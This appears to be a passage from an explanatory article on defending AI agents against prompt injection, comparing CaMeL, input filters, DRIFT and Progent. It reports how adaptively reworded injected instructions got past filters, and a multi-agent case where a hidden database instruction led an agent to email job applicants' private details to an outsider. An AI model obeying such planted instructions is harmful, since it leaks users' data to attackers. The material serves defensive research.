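If Maria asks only for a summary of the stranger's email, the program contains no step for sending files, and the email cannot add one. If she asks the assistant to send the stranger whatever he needs, the program includes that step, and the permission rule has to stop the transfer. CaMeL does not guarantee a good summary in either case, because the quarantined model still reads the email and the stranger's wording can mislead it.

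The rule can also block transfers that Maria wants, for example if the company hires a new accountant and nobody adds her to the list.

### Filters and rules against attackers who adapt

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences against prompt injection on five models. They first used a fixed set of injected instructions, then had a language model revise them over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini. The first three are filters that check the text for injected instructions. The fourth, DRIFT, restricts the agent's actions to a plan based on the user's request.

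| Defence | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Wording can still change a filter's decision, because the filter judges the text itself. A filter that blocked every fixed instruction let through more than a quarter of the revised ones. DRIFT was much safer, but it also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and the revised instructions may have exploited this.

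Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed without an attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls according to the user's request, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, revised instructions succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Strong protection does not always require a large loss of usefulness, at least on these tasks.

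The hardest requests to protect are those that let the text the assistant reads determine its actions, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Without a defence, the fixed instructions succeeded on 87.5% of such tasks on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 43% to 64% of more specific ones. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11%, often because their rules allowed only tools that read information. With only those tools, an assistant can read the to-do list but can't carry out the tasks on it. The user wants the assistant to follow instructions it finds in a document, so a defence that blocks all such instructions also blocks the request.

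Rules are also harder to write for some tools than for others. *INFUSE* tested CaMeL's main principle on agents that type commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. An adapted version of Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which did not reproduce the full CaMeL system. Typed commands are probably harder to write rules for partly because a single command can read, alter and send data in many different ways, whereas an email tool has a separate field for the recipient.

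### When one agent instructs another

Rules based on the source of a text fail if the software loses track of the source. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The second agent searched a database for the data, and the first passed a summary to the third, which sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database made the third agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

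The first two agents had correctly treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the first agent included the instruction in its request to the third, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. The method made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

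The researchers ran these tests without permission rules because they were studying only whether untrusted text could change the agents' plans. A rule about who may receive applicants' details could have blocked the email even after the third agent's plan had changed, as long as the software still had a record that the details were private.

### Judgements that depend on meaning

A company can decide who may receive its salary file before any email arrives, and software can check the recipient's address without understanding the message. But software can't check whether an essay is cruel without understanding the essay. A keyword filter would pass a courteous essay arguing that a classmate deserves to have no friends. A developer could have a language model label each essay as cruel or not, then apply a strict rule to the label. However, the essay's wording would affect the label, so the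 rule would be only as reliable as the model's judgement.

For the same reason, rules that check transfers and payments can't stop many jailbreaks. The attacker is the user, whose instructions the system trusts, and the harm may lie entirely in the text of the reply, which leaves no action to check.

A developer can sometimes base a decision on something software can check instead of on what a message means. For example, a hospital could give full answers about how much of a common medicine is dangerous only to users who log in as pharmacists, and no choice of words would get anyone else past the login. But the login only identifies the user and can't show whether the question is sincere. On a public website, it would also turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. To help that parent, the model has to judge what the message means.
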